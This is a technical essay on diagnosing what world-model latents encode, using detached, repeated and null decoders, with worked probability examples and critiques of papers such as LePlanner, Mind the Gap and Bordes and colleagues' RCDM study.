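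The encoder was frozen in this ablation, so the image loss couldn't add visual detail to the encoded latents and could only change the predictor's outputs. This loss rewards the predictor for outputting latents that decode into good images, even if they are further from the latent of the true future frame. The decoded rollouts would then make its predictions look more accurate than they are. The similar drop that Maes and colleagues found in LeWorldModel may have a different cause, because their encoder was still training and the image loss could change it too.

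Dreamer depends on its image loss much more heavily than DINO-WM does. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tested DreamerV3 without image reconstruction on Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like game scored on the different achievements an agent unlocks. The score was 3.2%, against a published 14.5% for the standard DreamerV3. Adding a replacement objective, in which the model's memory predicts an embedding of the next image, raised the score to 16.2%, although DreamerV3 still collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). The contrast with DINO-WM makes sense because DINOv2 had learned useful visual features before the world model was trained, while Dreamer's encoder starts from scratch and needs some loss to determine what information it keeps.

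In a jointly trained Dreamer, the image loss is responsible for much of what makes the latent useful. A good reconstruction is therefore weakest in this case as evidence that the model learned something from prediction.

Detaching the decoder still leaves more than one objective shaping the latent. Dreamer-CDP also learns to predict rewards, and its score fell from 16.2% to 12.7% when Hauri and Zenke blocked the gradients from reward prediction. If a detached decoder shows an object that earns the agent a reward, the latent may contain that object because of the reward loss. Crediting a particular objective requires removing the others one at a time, as in this experiment.

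A detached decoder can also make a poor latent look good. Zhou and colleagues compared several frozen encoders by decoding their predicted futures and scoring the images with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which lower is better. On Wall, a navigation task with two rooms joined by a door, world models built on ResNet, a standard image classifier, scored 0.002, close to DINO-WM's 0.0016. Yet planning succeeded in 12% of trials with ResNet and 96% with DINO-WM. This is probably because the image score is averaged over the whole frame, most of which the latent doesn't need to specify. The walls stay in the same place throughout this version of the task, so a decoder can store them in its weights, and the moving agent covers few pixels.

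### Comparing agents by their pictures

Decoded images can support a comparison between world models if each decoder had the same chance to learn from its model. Hauri and Zenke show example images for three training objectives: Dreamer's reconstruction, Dreamer-CDP's embedding prediction, and an objective with neither. The decoders for the last two trained behind a stop-gradient. Dreamer's decoder trained jointly with its model because Dreamer learns through reconstruction.

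The two detached decoders therefore allow a fair comparison between replacing reconstruction with embedding prediction and not replacing it. Comparing either model with Dreamer changes two things at once, because Dreamer's latent was trained to suit its decoder and the other latents were not. Training a new decoder on the frozen latents of all three models would remove this difference. The images are also only illustrations, with no measure of how well each decoder reconstructs unseen frames.

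Bredis and colleagues used the better design. They froze three trained agents, then trained a separate decoder on each agent's latents. The agents were their own NE-Dreamer, ordinary Dreamer, and R2-Dreamer, which replaces reconstruction with a loss that matches the latent to the encoding of the same frame. All three had the same model size and had trained for the same number of steps in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person navigation tasks.

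The claim that objects fade from the two rival agents' latents rests on one figure. It shows rows of decoded frames beside the real ones, with green circles around objects that NE-Dreamer preserves and red circles around objects that the others lose. No error is reported for each decoder, and there is no count of how often this happens across episodes, so a reader can't tell whether the episode shown is typical.

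Fading also has possible explanations other than forgetting. The agents see images of 64 × 64 pixels, so a 4 × 4 pixel object covers only 0.4% of the frame, and a decoder that minimises squared error can leave it out with very little increase in error. Dreamer's latents also include a random part, so a weakly encoded object could appear in some draws and not others. It is also a little odd that ordinary Dreamer would lose visible objects, because it is trained to reconstruct the current frame. Decoding the same latents with Dreamer's original decoder would show whether the new decoder caused the fading.

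None of this makes the claim unlikely. Most of NE-Dreamer's advantage on memory tasks disappears when its target is the current embedding instead of the next one. This supports the view that next-step prediction produces more useful latents, but it doesn't establish that objects fade from the other agents' latents. Showing that would require scoring many episodes without knowing which agent produced them, using several decoders per agent, and reporting how often an object visible in the real frame is missing from the decoded one.

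### Why predicted latents are harder to decode

So far the decoder has mostly received the kind of latent it trained on. Post-hoc decoders usually train on latents encoded from real frames, but during a rollout the dynamics can produce latents that the encoder would not produce from any real frame.

The training objective makes this likely. Suppose a block may either slide or tip. A deterministic predictor that minimises squared error outputs the average of the two possible latents, which need not correspond to any real scene. *MEND* reports a milder form of the problem, in which such a predictor's outputs are slightly atypical even when correct. A decoder that was never trained on such latents may draw a blur, a double image, or the nearest scene it was trained on. In the last case, the picture looks fine even though the prediction is wrong.

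The standard remedy is to also decode the latent of the true future, as *Mind the Gap* does. *LePlanner* shows three rows: the actual frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. It recommends reading the middle row first, because a fault that already appears there can't come from the dynamics.

*LePlanner* goes too far in attributing every difference between the actual and re-encoded rows to the decoder, because the encoder may have discarded the detail. Distinguishing these two causes requires a probe or a stronger decoder.

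How much the rows can show depends on the quality of the decoder, which is why it should come first in any report. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{largest possible pixel difference})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and every 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in squared error. On TwoRooms, a simple navigation task, the decoder in *LePlanner* reaches 54.8 dB on episodes it hasn't seen. This score needs a baseline, because most of the picture never changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, always drawing the average TwoRooms frame would already score about 27 dB. The decoder's squared error is 324 times lower than this baseline's, which is more informative than its PSNR alone.

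The much lower factor of 3.7 for Push-T was measured on frames from outside the training recordings. It was 7.1 on a split that held out individual frames of those recordings. Neighbouring frames in a recording are nearly identical, so that split tests the decoder on images close to those it trained on. The decoder's error was almost twice as high on frames from outside the recordings. *LePlanner* trained decoders for two of its four tasks and makes no claims about the other two based on decoded images.

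Results from another decoder for LeWorldModel latents suggest that much of the blur in *LePlanner*'s Push-T images came from its decoder. *Mind the Gap* trained a decoder of similar design and reports 36.89 dB for encoded latents. The *LePlanner* decoder reaches about 29 dB on fresh Push-T frames, again assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, so its squared error is roughly six times as large. The comparison is rough because the papers used different test frames and *Mind the Gap* doesn't say whether its split separated whole episodes. But if the latents are alike, they contain more information than the *LePlanner* decoder could reproduce.

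*Mind the Gap* reports 33.08 dB for predicted latents, which corresponds to about 2.4 times the squared error for encoded ones. This gap probably understates the prediction error, because the decoder trained first on encoded latents and then also on turning predicted latents into the true future frames, with half the weight. If the dynamics regularly placed the block too far left, the decoder could learn to draw it further right whenever it received a predicted latent, which would improve the picture without correcting the latent.

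A decoder not trained on predicted latents may draw them badly for reasons unrelated to the prediction, while one trained on them may correct their mistakes. Training both and reporting the error of each would be sensible. If the two decoders disagree about a detail, the images can't be used to tell whether the prediction was right.

The main diagnostic figure in *Mind the Gap* has a related weakness. It compares intermediate goals that the planner generated with goals taken from real future frames, and the generated ones look diffuse. But only the generated goals went through the decoder, and the others are camera images, which would look sharper in any case.

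Two other results support the paper's conclusion that the generated goals are poor. A second planner, restricted to action sequences close to those in the training data, produces sharper goals through the same decoder. The error of the first predicted latent is also higher with the planner's actions (0.347) than with actions from the data (0.081). This measurement doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder can't explain the difference.

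### Finding the stage that failed

Comparing the three rows narrows down where an error arose, one detail at a time:

| Actual frame and re-encoded frame | Re-encoded frame and decoded prediction | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No visible error, though the decoder may have supplied the detail both times |
| Agree | Differ | The dynamics, or a decoder that handles predicted latents badly |
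| Differ | Agree | The encoder or the decoder |
| Differ | Differ | The encoder or decoder first, since the dynamics can't be judged on this detail yet |

Agreement across all three rows is the easiest result to misread. If the latent never recorded the lamp, the decoder draws it lit in both decoded rows, so both match the actual frame whenever the real lamp is lit. Frames with an unlit lamp would expose the omission, because both decoded rows would still show it lit. In those frames, if the encoded latent records the lamp but the prediction loses it, the re-encoded frame shows the lamp unlit and the decoded prediction shows it lit.

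*LePlanner* shows a clear error in the dynamics in a TwoRooms rollout, where the real agent passes through a doorway while the predicted one stalls against the wall. The re-encoded frames follow the real agent throughout, so the encoder keeps its position and the decoder can draw it. The error can also be measured without the decoder. The squared difference between predicted and encoded latents is 0.101 after the first block of actions and at least 1.85 afterwards, although padding in the later blocks makes the exact ratio unreliable. The paper's explanation, that a smooth predictor crosses walls when it shouldn't, doesn't fit this episode, because the predicted agent fails to go through a doorway that it should.

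On Push-T, the latent error grows gradually, from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks, and the T-shaped block in the decoded images stays close to its true position. Latent distances measure the error without involving the decoder's prior, but they don't show which detail is wrong. The decoded images show this as long as the decoder can draw the detail.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* offers a broader account of how errors arise at each stage. It studies a model with 350 million parameters, similar to Dreamer 4, trained on 200 simulated control tasks. The paper distinguishes three kinds of hallucination:

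- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the observed frame. Given a maze that was not in the training data, for instance, the model may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it knows.
- In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the prediction looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. Shuffling the actions between examples exposes this, because the prediction error barely changes.
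- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, a longer rollout arrives at an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The maze is an example of a prior replacing what the camera recorded. This happens before the model predicts anything, so the re-encoded frame and the decoded prediction could both show the same wrong walls. Detecting the error requires a comparison with the actual frame.

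To detect such errors while a model is running, when no true future is available, the paper decodes a predicted latent, encodes the resulting image and measures how far the latent has moved:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

A large value suggests that the latent doesn't correspond to an image the encoder and decoder can represent. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, this measure and two others based on the dynamics tracked the model's rollout error. The paper divides each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three.

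A small $u_r$, however, is poor evidence that the decoder hasn't invented details. Suppose the encoder discards the lamp and the decoder adds one to the image. When that image is re-encoded, the encoder discards the added lamp too, so the latent is unchanged and $u_r$ is zero. The measure can detect latents that change when decoded and re-encoded, but not details that the decoder adds and the encoder discards.

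*MEND* tests frozen DINO-WM models without using the decoder. It counts a predicted latent as hallucinated if the environment could not have produced that state. Some of these states are impossible under any action, such as an agent inside a wall. Others are possible but don't follow from the action taken, such as an agent that moved left when told to move right.

The detector is a small network trained only on real transitions. Researchers add noise to the latent of a true next state, and the network learns which direction leads back to a valid one. The hallucination score for a prediction is the length of the correction the network outputs. Because a DINO-WM latent is a grid, the score also shows which patches of the scene look wrong. In long rollouts, the highest-scoring fifth of the patches accounted for over 80% of the total error, compared with about a third after a single step.

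On two navigation tasks, the detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.80, which means that at best it would rank a random hallucinated prediction as more suspicious than a random correct one about 80% of the time. That is useful for finding rollouts to inspect, but not enough to confirm that any one of them is correct. This version also ignores the action, so it isn't designed to catch a reachable state that follows from a different action.

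The detector's score helps to distinguish prediction errors from decoding errors. If the decoded agent stands inside a wall and the detector flags the latent in that patch, the dynamics are the likely source. If the detector doesn't flag the latent, the decoder is more suspect. The detector cannot identify details that the latent omits, since a latent without a lamp, for example, can still be a valid prediction.

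### Decoders that also see the past

All of this assumes that the decoder receives one latent for one frame, as the decoders in *LePlanner* and *Mind the Gap* do. If it also receives information from earlier frames, a detail in the picture may have come from those frames instead of the latent. Detaching the decoder doesn't prevent this, because a stop-gradient only blocks gradients from flowing back into the model during training.

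Dreamer's decoder is a mild case, because the memory $h$ that it reads alongside $z$ is part of the latent. A floor colour stored in $h$ several frames ago is still in the latent, and the policy can use it too. The decoded image is misleading only if someone attributes the colour to $z$ or to the current observation.

Dreamer 4's decoder is harder to interpret because it can copy a brown floor from an earlier latent even if the dynamics have since lost the colour. The rollout then looks consistent, although the floor's colour is no longer available to any part of the system that reads only the current latent.

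To test whether the decoder takes the brown colour of a floor from earlier latents, a researcher can keep the current latent and replace the earlier ones with latents from an episode with a grey floor. If the floor turns grey, the decoder took the colour from the earlier latents. If it stays brown, the colour came from either the current latent or the decoder's prior, and repeating the test with a different current latent helps to tell which. But such mixtures are unfamiliar to the decoder, so a strange-looking picture doesn't prove much either way.

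Researchers can run a cleaner test by training a second decoder on the same frozen latents and giving it only one latent at a time. If the original decoder draws the floor in the right colour in new episodes and the single-latent decoder can't, the original probably got the colour from earlier frames. The comparison is fair only if the second decoder can draw floor colours at all, which researchers can check on latents known to contain them.

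When retraining is impractical, a long rollout can serve as a partial control. If the decoder receives latents from the previous eight frames, then from the ninth predicted frame onwards none of them come from real observations. If a floor keeps its correct colour up to that point and then changes, the decoder was probably copying the colour from the last observed frames.

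## Decoding the same latent many times

A decoder that can't influence the world model can still fill in details that the latent doesn't specify. If the decoder is stochastic, a researcher can see some of these additions by decoding the same latent repeatedly. The latent and the decoder's weights stay the same, so any difference between the images comes from the random noise.

The procedure has four steps:

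1. Encode a real frame, or take one predicted latent from a rollout, and save its numbers.
2. Decode the saved latent several times, starting from new random noise each time.
3. Record the details of interest in every image, such as the side of the block or the colour of the floor.
4. Compare how much each detail varies between the images.

Each decoding has to start from new noise. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a paper on making generated images more varied, reports that a diffusion model's first rough estimate already shows the overall layout, main colours and placement of objects. If a researcher reuses the starting noise, the layout may stay the same for that reason alone.

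The noise must also be unrelated to the real frame. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) built a decoder that receives a latent of 512 numbers along with the noise. They can run it backwards from a real photograph to find the noise that reproduces the photograph almost exactly. That noise holds details the latent lacks, so the near-perfect copy doesn't show what the latent contains. When they kept the latent and drew new noise, only minor details such as hair and skin changed, while a different latent produced a completely different person. They trained the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder had learned to put what this decoder needed into the latent.

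### The common-and-varying rule

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, proposed that a latent encodes whatever all the images decoded from it share and doesn't retain whatever varies greatly between them.

They applied the rule to image-recognition networks, using a post-hoc diffusion decoder called RCDM. The decoder learns to predict the noise added to a photograph, given the noisy photograph and the latent of the clean one. A linear layer reduces the latent from 2,048 numbers to 512, which adjust the decoder's internal signals at every stage, so the latent can affect both the layout and the fine texture.

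Most of the networks were self-supervised, meaning they learned from photographs without labels. During training, such a network usually has a backbone, which computes the latent, and a small projector network, which converts the latent into the output that the training objective scores. Users generally discard the projector after training because classification works better from the latent than from the projector's output.

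Bordes and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of latent and generated seven images from each latent. Images decoded from the same backbone latent differed little, and even the pose and size of an animal stayed the same. Images decoded from the same projector latent varied far more. Linear classifiers were also less accurate on the projector's output than on the backbone's, by between 7.9 and 10.1 percentage points for the four methods tested. These networks are trained to disregard changes such as recolouring, and the images suggest that most of this happens in the projector.

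Comparing the two sets of images gives stronger evidence than either set alone, because both decoders had the same design and were trained on the same photographs. Their priors should therefore be similar, so the difference in variety probably comes from the latents.

The method can also help explain why a network fails. One network reached 95% accuracy on its training images but only about 20% on new ones. Its training images had been altered only by cropping, without the usual colour changes. Images decoded from its latent of a guitar had the right colours but no trace of the guitar's shape, which suggested the network had learned mostly colour and texture.

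### Eight draws from the four-detail example

The rule is less reliable for a single latent. Suppose the real frame in the four-detail example has the block on the left, the shadow on the right, a lit lamp and a grey floor. The latent stores only that the block is on the left, and an ideal stochastic decoder decodes it eight times.

For each detail, the table shows the probability that all eight draws would match the real frame if the latent did not store that detail. If the latent did store it, all eight would certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability in the table.

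| Detail | Chance of eight matches if the latent doesn't store it | Likelihood ratio of eight matches |
|---|---|---|
| Block | $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$ | 256 |
| Shadow, implied by the block | $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$ | 1.2 |
| Lamp | $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ | 1.5 |
| Floor | $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$ | 256 |

The rule works well for the block and the floor. The block is on the left in every image, which is strong evidence that the latent stores its position. The floor colour almost always varies, because all eight draws give the same colour in only 2 of every 256 sets.

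For the lamp, the rule gives the wrong answer about two times in three. All eight images show the lamp lit, so a viewer who follows the rule concludes that the latent encodes it. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which should raise someone's confidence from 50% to just 60%.

More draws would help, but it takes 59 lit lamps in a row to reach a likelihood ratio of about 20, the same evidence as one decoded image that correctly shows an unlit lamp. This assumes that the decoder draws unlit lamps as often as it should. If it draws them only once in 1,000 images, 59 lit lamps give a likelihood ratio of just 1.06.

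Small samples can also miss a detail that varies quite often. If a detail departs from its usual form in 31% of draws, there is about a 5% chance that eight draws will all show the usual form. The chance is the same for a detail that departs in 35% of draws when there are seven draws, and for one that departs in 63% when there are three.

### Comparing different latents

A better test is to decode latents from frames where the lamp is lit and frames where it is unlit, for example 20 of each, with eight decodes per latent. If the latent stores whether the lamp is lit, the decoded lamps will match the real ones. If it doesn't, about 95% of the decoded lamps will be lit in both groups.

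The share of a detail's variation that depends on the latent, defined earlier, summarises this comparison. To estimate it from the images, the researcher first averages the detail over the $K$ draws for each latent. Let $V_m$ be the variance of these averages between latents and $V_w$ the typical variance between draws of one latent. Then:

$$\text{share} \approx \frac{V_m - V_w/K}{V_m - V_w/K + V_w}$$

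The correction $V_w/K$ is needed because averages of a few random draws differ by chance. Without it, a detail that doesn't depend on the latent would appear to have a share of about $1/(K+1)$, or 11% with eight draws. Using the same eight noise samples for every latent reduces the chance differences further, but the correction no longer applies in this form.

Bordes and colleagues also compared different latents. They altered a photograph in several ways, encoded each altered version and drew three images from every latent. When they removed the colour, the decoded images lost their colour too. Three images is a small sample, but a decoder trained mostly on colour photographs would rarely draw three grey ones by chance, so the backbone's latent must record whether a photograph is in colour. The latent also recorded the object's scale and the background's colours. Shifting the photograph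 vertically made no visible difference to the decoded images.

Comparing latents doesn't show whether the latent stores a detail or only implies it, so testing for a stored shadow still requires frames with the shadow on the unusual side. It also doesn't show whether the image is correct, since a decoder that consistently swapped left and right would still have a share of 1.

### Encoding the images again

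Differences between images decoded from the same latent are evidence about that latent only if the decoder followed it. To check this, Bordes and colleagues pass each decoded image back through the encoder. They then rank the ImageNet validation photographs by how closely their latents match the new one, and record the rank of the original photograph, with 1 being the closest match.

The mean rank was 1.00 for DINO, a self-supervised network, and between 1.00 and 1.16 for three others. It was 5.65 for a network trained with class labels. Bordes and colleagues attribute the difference to training with labels, which gives all photographs of one class similar latents. A small decoding error is then enough to make another photograph of the same class the closest match.

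If this explanation is right, the rank depends on both the decoder's accuracy and how far apart the photographs' latents are. When the latents are far apart, a decoder can lose some of the information in a latent and still get a rank of 1. Frames from a robot recording would be a harder test because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The larger weakness is that this check, like $u_r$ (the measure of how far a latent moves after decoding and re-encoding), cannot detect a mistake in a detail the encoder ignores. In the four-detail example, an image with the wrong floor, an unlit lamp and the shadow on the wrong side still encodes to exactly "left".

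Re-encoding is therefore better evidence that the latent lacks a detail than that it contains one. If images with grey and brown floors both return to the original latent, the encoder doesn't distinguish the colours, so the latent doesn't store the floor's colour. But if every image shows a lit lamp and returns to the original latent, the encoder may either record the lamp or ignore it.

A researcher can separate these two cases by editing the lamp out of a decoded image and encoding the edited image again. If the latent doesn't change, the encoder ignores the lamp. If the latent changes, the encoder probably responds to the lamp, although it might be responding to traces of the editing.

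### When the decoder makes the images agree

A deterministic decoder returns the same image every time it decodes a given latent. Everything in the image is therefore constant, whether or not the latent specified it, and the likelihood ratio is 1. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* uses a deterministic feed-forward decoder, so repeated decoding couldn't test the paper's suggestion that the decoder had added a block in the wrong place.

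A decoder can also receive noise and learn to ignore it. Training with squared pixel error encourages this, because random variation in an image adds to its expected error. Selecting decoders by pixel error similarly favors those whose outputs vary less. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion decoder outperformed a regression decoder on two measures of realism in all four environments tested. The regression decoder scored better only on PSNR, which the paper interprets as a sign of blur. Choosing by PSNR alone would therefore favor the regression decoder, which is less suitable for this test.

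Guidance is a less obvious cause of agreement. Many diffusion models use a technique called classifier-free guidance to follow their input more closely. At every denoising step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the latent $z$ and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+\beta)\,\epsilon(x_\tau, z) - \beta\,\epsilon(x_\tau, \varnothing)$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the partly denoised image, $\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $\varnothing$ stands for the missing latent. With $\beta = 0$, the decoder samples normally. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* describes the effect as sampling from a sharpened distribution, approximately:

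$$p_w(x \mid z) \propto p(x)\,p(z \mid x)^w, \qquad w = 1 + \beta$$

The paper gives the exponent as $\beta$, but it must be $1 + \beta$ for $\beta = 0 $ to correspond to normal sampling. Raising $w$ favours images that fit the latent especially well and suppresses less likely alternatives.

Suppose the latent in the four-detail example also includes an unreliable clue that matches the floor's colour in 60% of frames. Without guidance, the decoder draws the colour indicated by the clue 60% of the time, and all eight images show that colour in only 1.7% of sets. With $w = 7.5$, the probability of drawing it rises to:

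$$\frac{0.6^{7.5}}{0.6^{7.5} + 0.4^{7.5}} \approx 0.95$$

All eight images now show the indicated colour in 69% of sets. This makes the floor colour look firmly stored in the latent, although the decoded colour matches the real one in only 59% of frames.

Comparing different latents doesn't correct the error that guidance introduces. The guided images change colour whenever the clue changes, so the estimated share is 0.83 when the true value is 0.04. Researchers have to turn guidance off, or at least report its strength and check the decoded details against the real frames.

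In this ideal version, guidance can't affect a detail about which the latent has no information, such as the lamp. Real networks only approximate the formula, and several studies of image generators have measured a broader loss of variety:

- In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in the image generator Stable Diffusion lowered two measures of diversity. One was recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, and the other was the Vendi score, an estimate of the number of distinct images.
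- *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) compared the network's initial estimates for 20 different noise samples. Standard guidance significantly reduced the variance between them.
- *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined when guidance has this effect. Its theory predicts that strong guidance early in denoising reduces variety in the overall scene and that strong guidance late reduces variety in small details. In one example with strong late guidance, a prompt for a futuristic city produced nearly identical flying cars in image after image.
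- *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) plots guided samples clustering in the centre of the data distribution.

These studies used general image generators rather than world-model decoders. A world model's latent usually specifies more about an image than a text prompt does, so the size of the effect may differ. RCDM does not use classifier guidance, a related technique that steers the image with a separate classifier.

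A direct check on any stochastic decoder is to compare how often it draws a feature with how often that feature is present in the true frames. If the decoder draws a brown floor in 75% of many samples for each frame in a group, about 75% of those frames should actually have a brown floor. If only 55% do, the decoder's samples agree with each other more than the latent justifies.

### When the decoder makes the images differ

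If a detail varies across the images, the latent may still contain it in a form that the decoder hasn't learned to use. Variation alone therefore doesn't show that the latent lacks the detail.

Bordes and colleagues tested street scenes in which a flat colour marks the area of each object. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructed these scenes badly from DINO's latents. They then trained another decoder on such scenes, using the same frozen DINO network, and it reconstructed them almost exactly, so the latents had contained the information all along. They recommend training or adjusting the decoder on the type of image under study.

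A decoder can also fail because it hasn't trained long enough. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* shows reconstructions of one held-out frame at several stages of decoder training. The reconstructions grow steadily more accurate even though the latent is frozen, so the early errors came from the decoder. Before interpreting variation between decodings as information missing from the latent, a researcher should check that further training no longer reduces it.

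Re-encoding the decoded images can help here as well. Suppose they show the block at several angles. If their latents differ clearly from the original one, the encoder evidently encodes the angle, so the decoder has probably rendered it incorrectly. If the images all re-encode to the original latent, the encoder has discarded the angle.

### Repeated decoding of predicted latents

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the method to predicted latents. Its model, I-JEPA, receives part of a photograph and predicts the latents of a hidden region. I-JEPA predicts a missing area rather than a future frame, but the same problem arises because the predictor never receives the region the decoder has to draw.

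The researchers froze I-JEPA, averaged the predicted latents over all patches of the hidden region, and decoded the average with RCDM several times, using different noise each time. The images consistently showed suitable object parts in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car. Fine details and backgrounds varied, and the paper concludes that the predictor discards them. It also concludes that the predictor correctly captures uncertainty about position.

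The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about position, because averaging over the patches can remove information about where things are before the decoder receives anything. If a bird's back appears higher in one image than in another, the predictor may have been uncertain about its position, or the averaging may have removed a position that the predictor specified. A fair comparison would average the encoded latents of the real hidden region and decode them in the same way. If the position varied just as much in those images, the variation would not be evidence of uncertainty in the predictor.

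The paper also compares I-JEPA's encoder with one trained by another method, MSN. Images decoded from MSN's latents vary more in pose, scale and number of objects than those decoded from I-JEPA's. The two networks also differ in size and patch size, so the training method may not be the only cause.

*Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025), a later paper on image search, trains an RCDM decoder on its frozen model and repeats the rule almost word for word. Its "world model" predicts the content missing from a reference image, not the result of a robot's actions.

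RoboJEPA, by Zholus and colleagues, has a decoder for robot rollouts that would suit this method well. Its predictor is deterministic, but its diffusion decoder can sample different videos from the same predicted latents. The decoder also has to fill in some of the motion, because the encoder processes only one frame in four during decoder training. When the model predicts 5 latents per second, the decoder turns them into video at 20 frames per second.

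There is only one latent for every four frames. If a gripper is open in one latent and closed in the next, the decoder has to fill in when it closes. The paper's main figure shows one decoded rollout for each of three model sizes, so it can't show how much of this motion the latents determine. Decoding each rollout several times would show whether the gripper always closes at the same moment.

When the latent is a prediction, the predictor can also cause the decoded images to vary. If a deterministic predictor averages the latents for a block on the left and a block on the right, the decoder might draw the block on the left in some images and on the right in others, just as it might if the encoder had never recorded the block's position. Encoding the true future frame and decoding that latent eight times too would distinguish the two causes. If the block is in the same place in all eight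 images, the encoder records its position and the prediction has lost it.

### Decoder noise and uncertain futures

Many world models, including DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, are stochastic, so running one twice can give different latents before the decoder adds any noise. With these models, a researcher has to save one predicted latent and decode it repeatedly, because rerunning the whole rollout would mix variation in the predicted future with variation in the missing details the decoder fills in.

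A researcher can separate the world model's variation from the decoder's by sampling several latents and decoding each one several times. Suppose a model considers the left and right positions of a block equally likely and chooses one in each rollout, while its latents contain nothing about the floor. The researcher saves ten predicted latents, one from each of ten rollouts, and decodes each one eight times. The block stays on one side in all eight images from the same latent but changes sides between latents. The floor varies among the images from every latent. With only one image per latent, both the block's position and the floor would vary from image to image, and the researcher couldn't tell which variation came from the world model.

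*Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026) studied the first kind of variation. Its world model uses diffusion to predict latents in a driving game where the track ahead is hidden, so several continuations are possible. Lindenberg and Chitta generated 100 rollouts from the same starting frame and actions, decoded each rollout's final latent with a post-hoc decoder, and measured the average perceptual difference between pairs of images.

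With one denoising step, the model typically produced only one continuation of the track. With more steps, the predicted tracks varied substantially more. Driving also became slightly worse, but by no more than the difference between training runs.

In the one-step result, the rollouts agreed on a track that could not have been visible in the model's input. Each predicted latent may well have specified that track, so the decoder need not have added it, but the agreement was not evidence about the real track.

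The number of denoising steps can have a similar effect. A diffusion decoder's first estimate from pure noise is close to the average image that a squared-error decoder produces, so a decoder that stops after one step tends to return nearly the same image each time. Repeating some of the draws with more steps would show whether the agreement depends on the number of steps.

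## Decoders trained on shuffled or uninformative latents

A null decoder can expose details, such as the lit lamp, that repeated decoding misses because the decoder adds them in the same way almost every time. It shows what the decoder draws without information from the latent. It has the same design as the normal decoder and trains on the same frames for the same number of steps, but its latents carry no information about the images they are paired with. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle the latents, so that each frame is paired with the latent of some other frame.

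Shuffling changes which latent is paired with each image but almost nothing else. The null decoder is still trained on the same images equally often, and its latents have the same range of values. If it still reproduces a detail as well as the normal decoder does, the latent wasn't needed for that detail.

### What an ideal null decoder draws

After a random shuffle, the latent and the frame are statistically independent, so knowing the latent doesn't change the probability of any image:

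$$p_{\text{null}}(x \mid z) = p(x)$$

When the latents are shuffled or uninformative, a decoder trained with squared error learns to draw the average training image, $\mathbb{E}[x]$, for every latent. A diffusion decoder learns to sample from the distribution of training images, $p(x)$, so it draws a random but realistic frame.

In the four-detail example, the average image has a block and a shadow at half strength on each side, a floor between grey and brown, and a lamp at 95% brightness. Only the lamp looks normal, and it looks identical to the lamp in the normal decoder's picture.

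The diffusion version is much harder to tell from a working decoder. The lamp is lit in 95% of its images and the shadow falls opposite the block in 98%, because both regularities are in the training frames. But the block and shadow are each on the correct side only half the time. A shadow is therefore evidence about the latent if it regularly matches the real frame, not if it merely fits the block in the same image.

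Comparing the errors of the two decoders gives the share of a detail's variation that depends on the latent. If both decoders are ideal and minimise squared error:

$$1 - \frac{\text{normal decoder's error}}{\text{null decoder's error}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z])}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

For the shadow, the share is $1 - 0.0196/0.25 \approx 0.92$, as before. For the lamp, both errors are 0.0475, so the share is zero. Ideal stochastic decoders give the same shares, since sampling doubles both errors.

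The average-image baseline in *LePlanner* is in effect a null decoder that needs no training. On Push-T, the baseline's error is 3.7 times that of the paper's decoder, so the latents account for roughly 73% of the variation in the pixels. On TwoRooms, it is 324 times as large, which gives 99.7%. A better decoder might raise both figures. But they are computed over whole images, where a small lamp contributes little, so a researcher interested in the lamp has to score it separately and include frames in which it is unlit. The null decoder draws an unlit lamp correctly only 5% of the time.

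### Making sure the control is empty

For a squared-error decoder, the average image can often replace a trained null decoder, because it is the ideal output when the latent carries no information. Training a null decoder is still useful with diffusion, where its samples show how convincing images can look when they come from the prior alone. It can also reveal information that reaches the decoder by a route other than the latent.

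If the latents are shuffled only once, each keeps the same wrong frame throughout training, and a large decoder can memorise the pairs and produce sharp copies of training frames. Reshuffling on every pass through the data prevents this. In video, each latent should also be paired with a frame from another episode, because frames two steps apart show almost the same scene.

Some decoders, such as Dreamer 4's, also receive earlier frames. Shuffling only the current latent then shows how much the decoder can copy or infer from those frames. If a decoder trained this way still draws the floor in the right colour, the normal decoder didn't need the current latent to do so. Shuffling all the inputs together would make a colour copied from earlier frames seem to come from the current latent.

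Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running a negative control through the entire analysis, including the data splits and any rule for choosing which results to show. A control that replaces only the latents measures the decoder's prior but misses other effects, such as that of picking the best sample for a figure. They also advise reporting exactly what the control lacked, because the false-positive rate depends on it.

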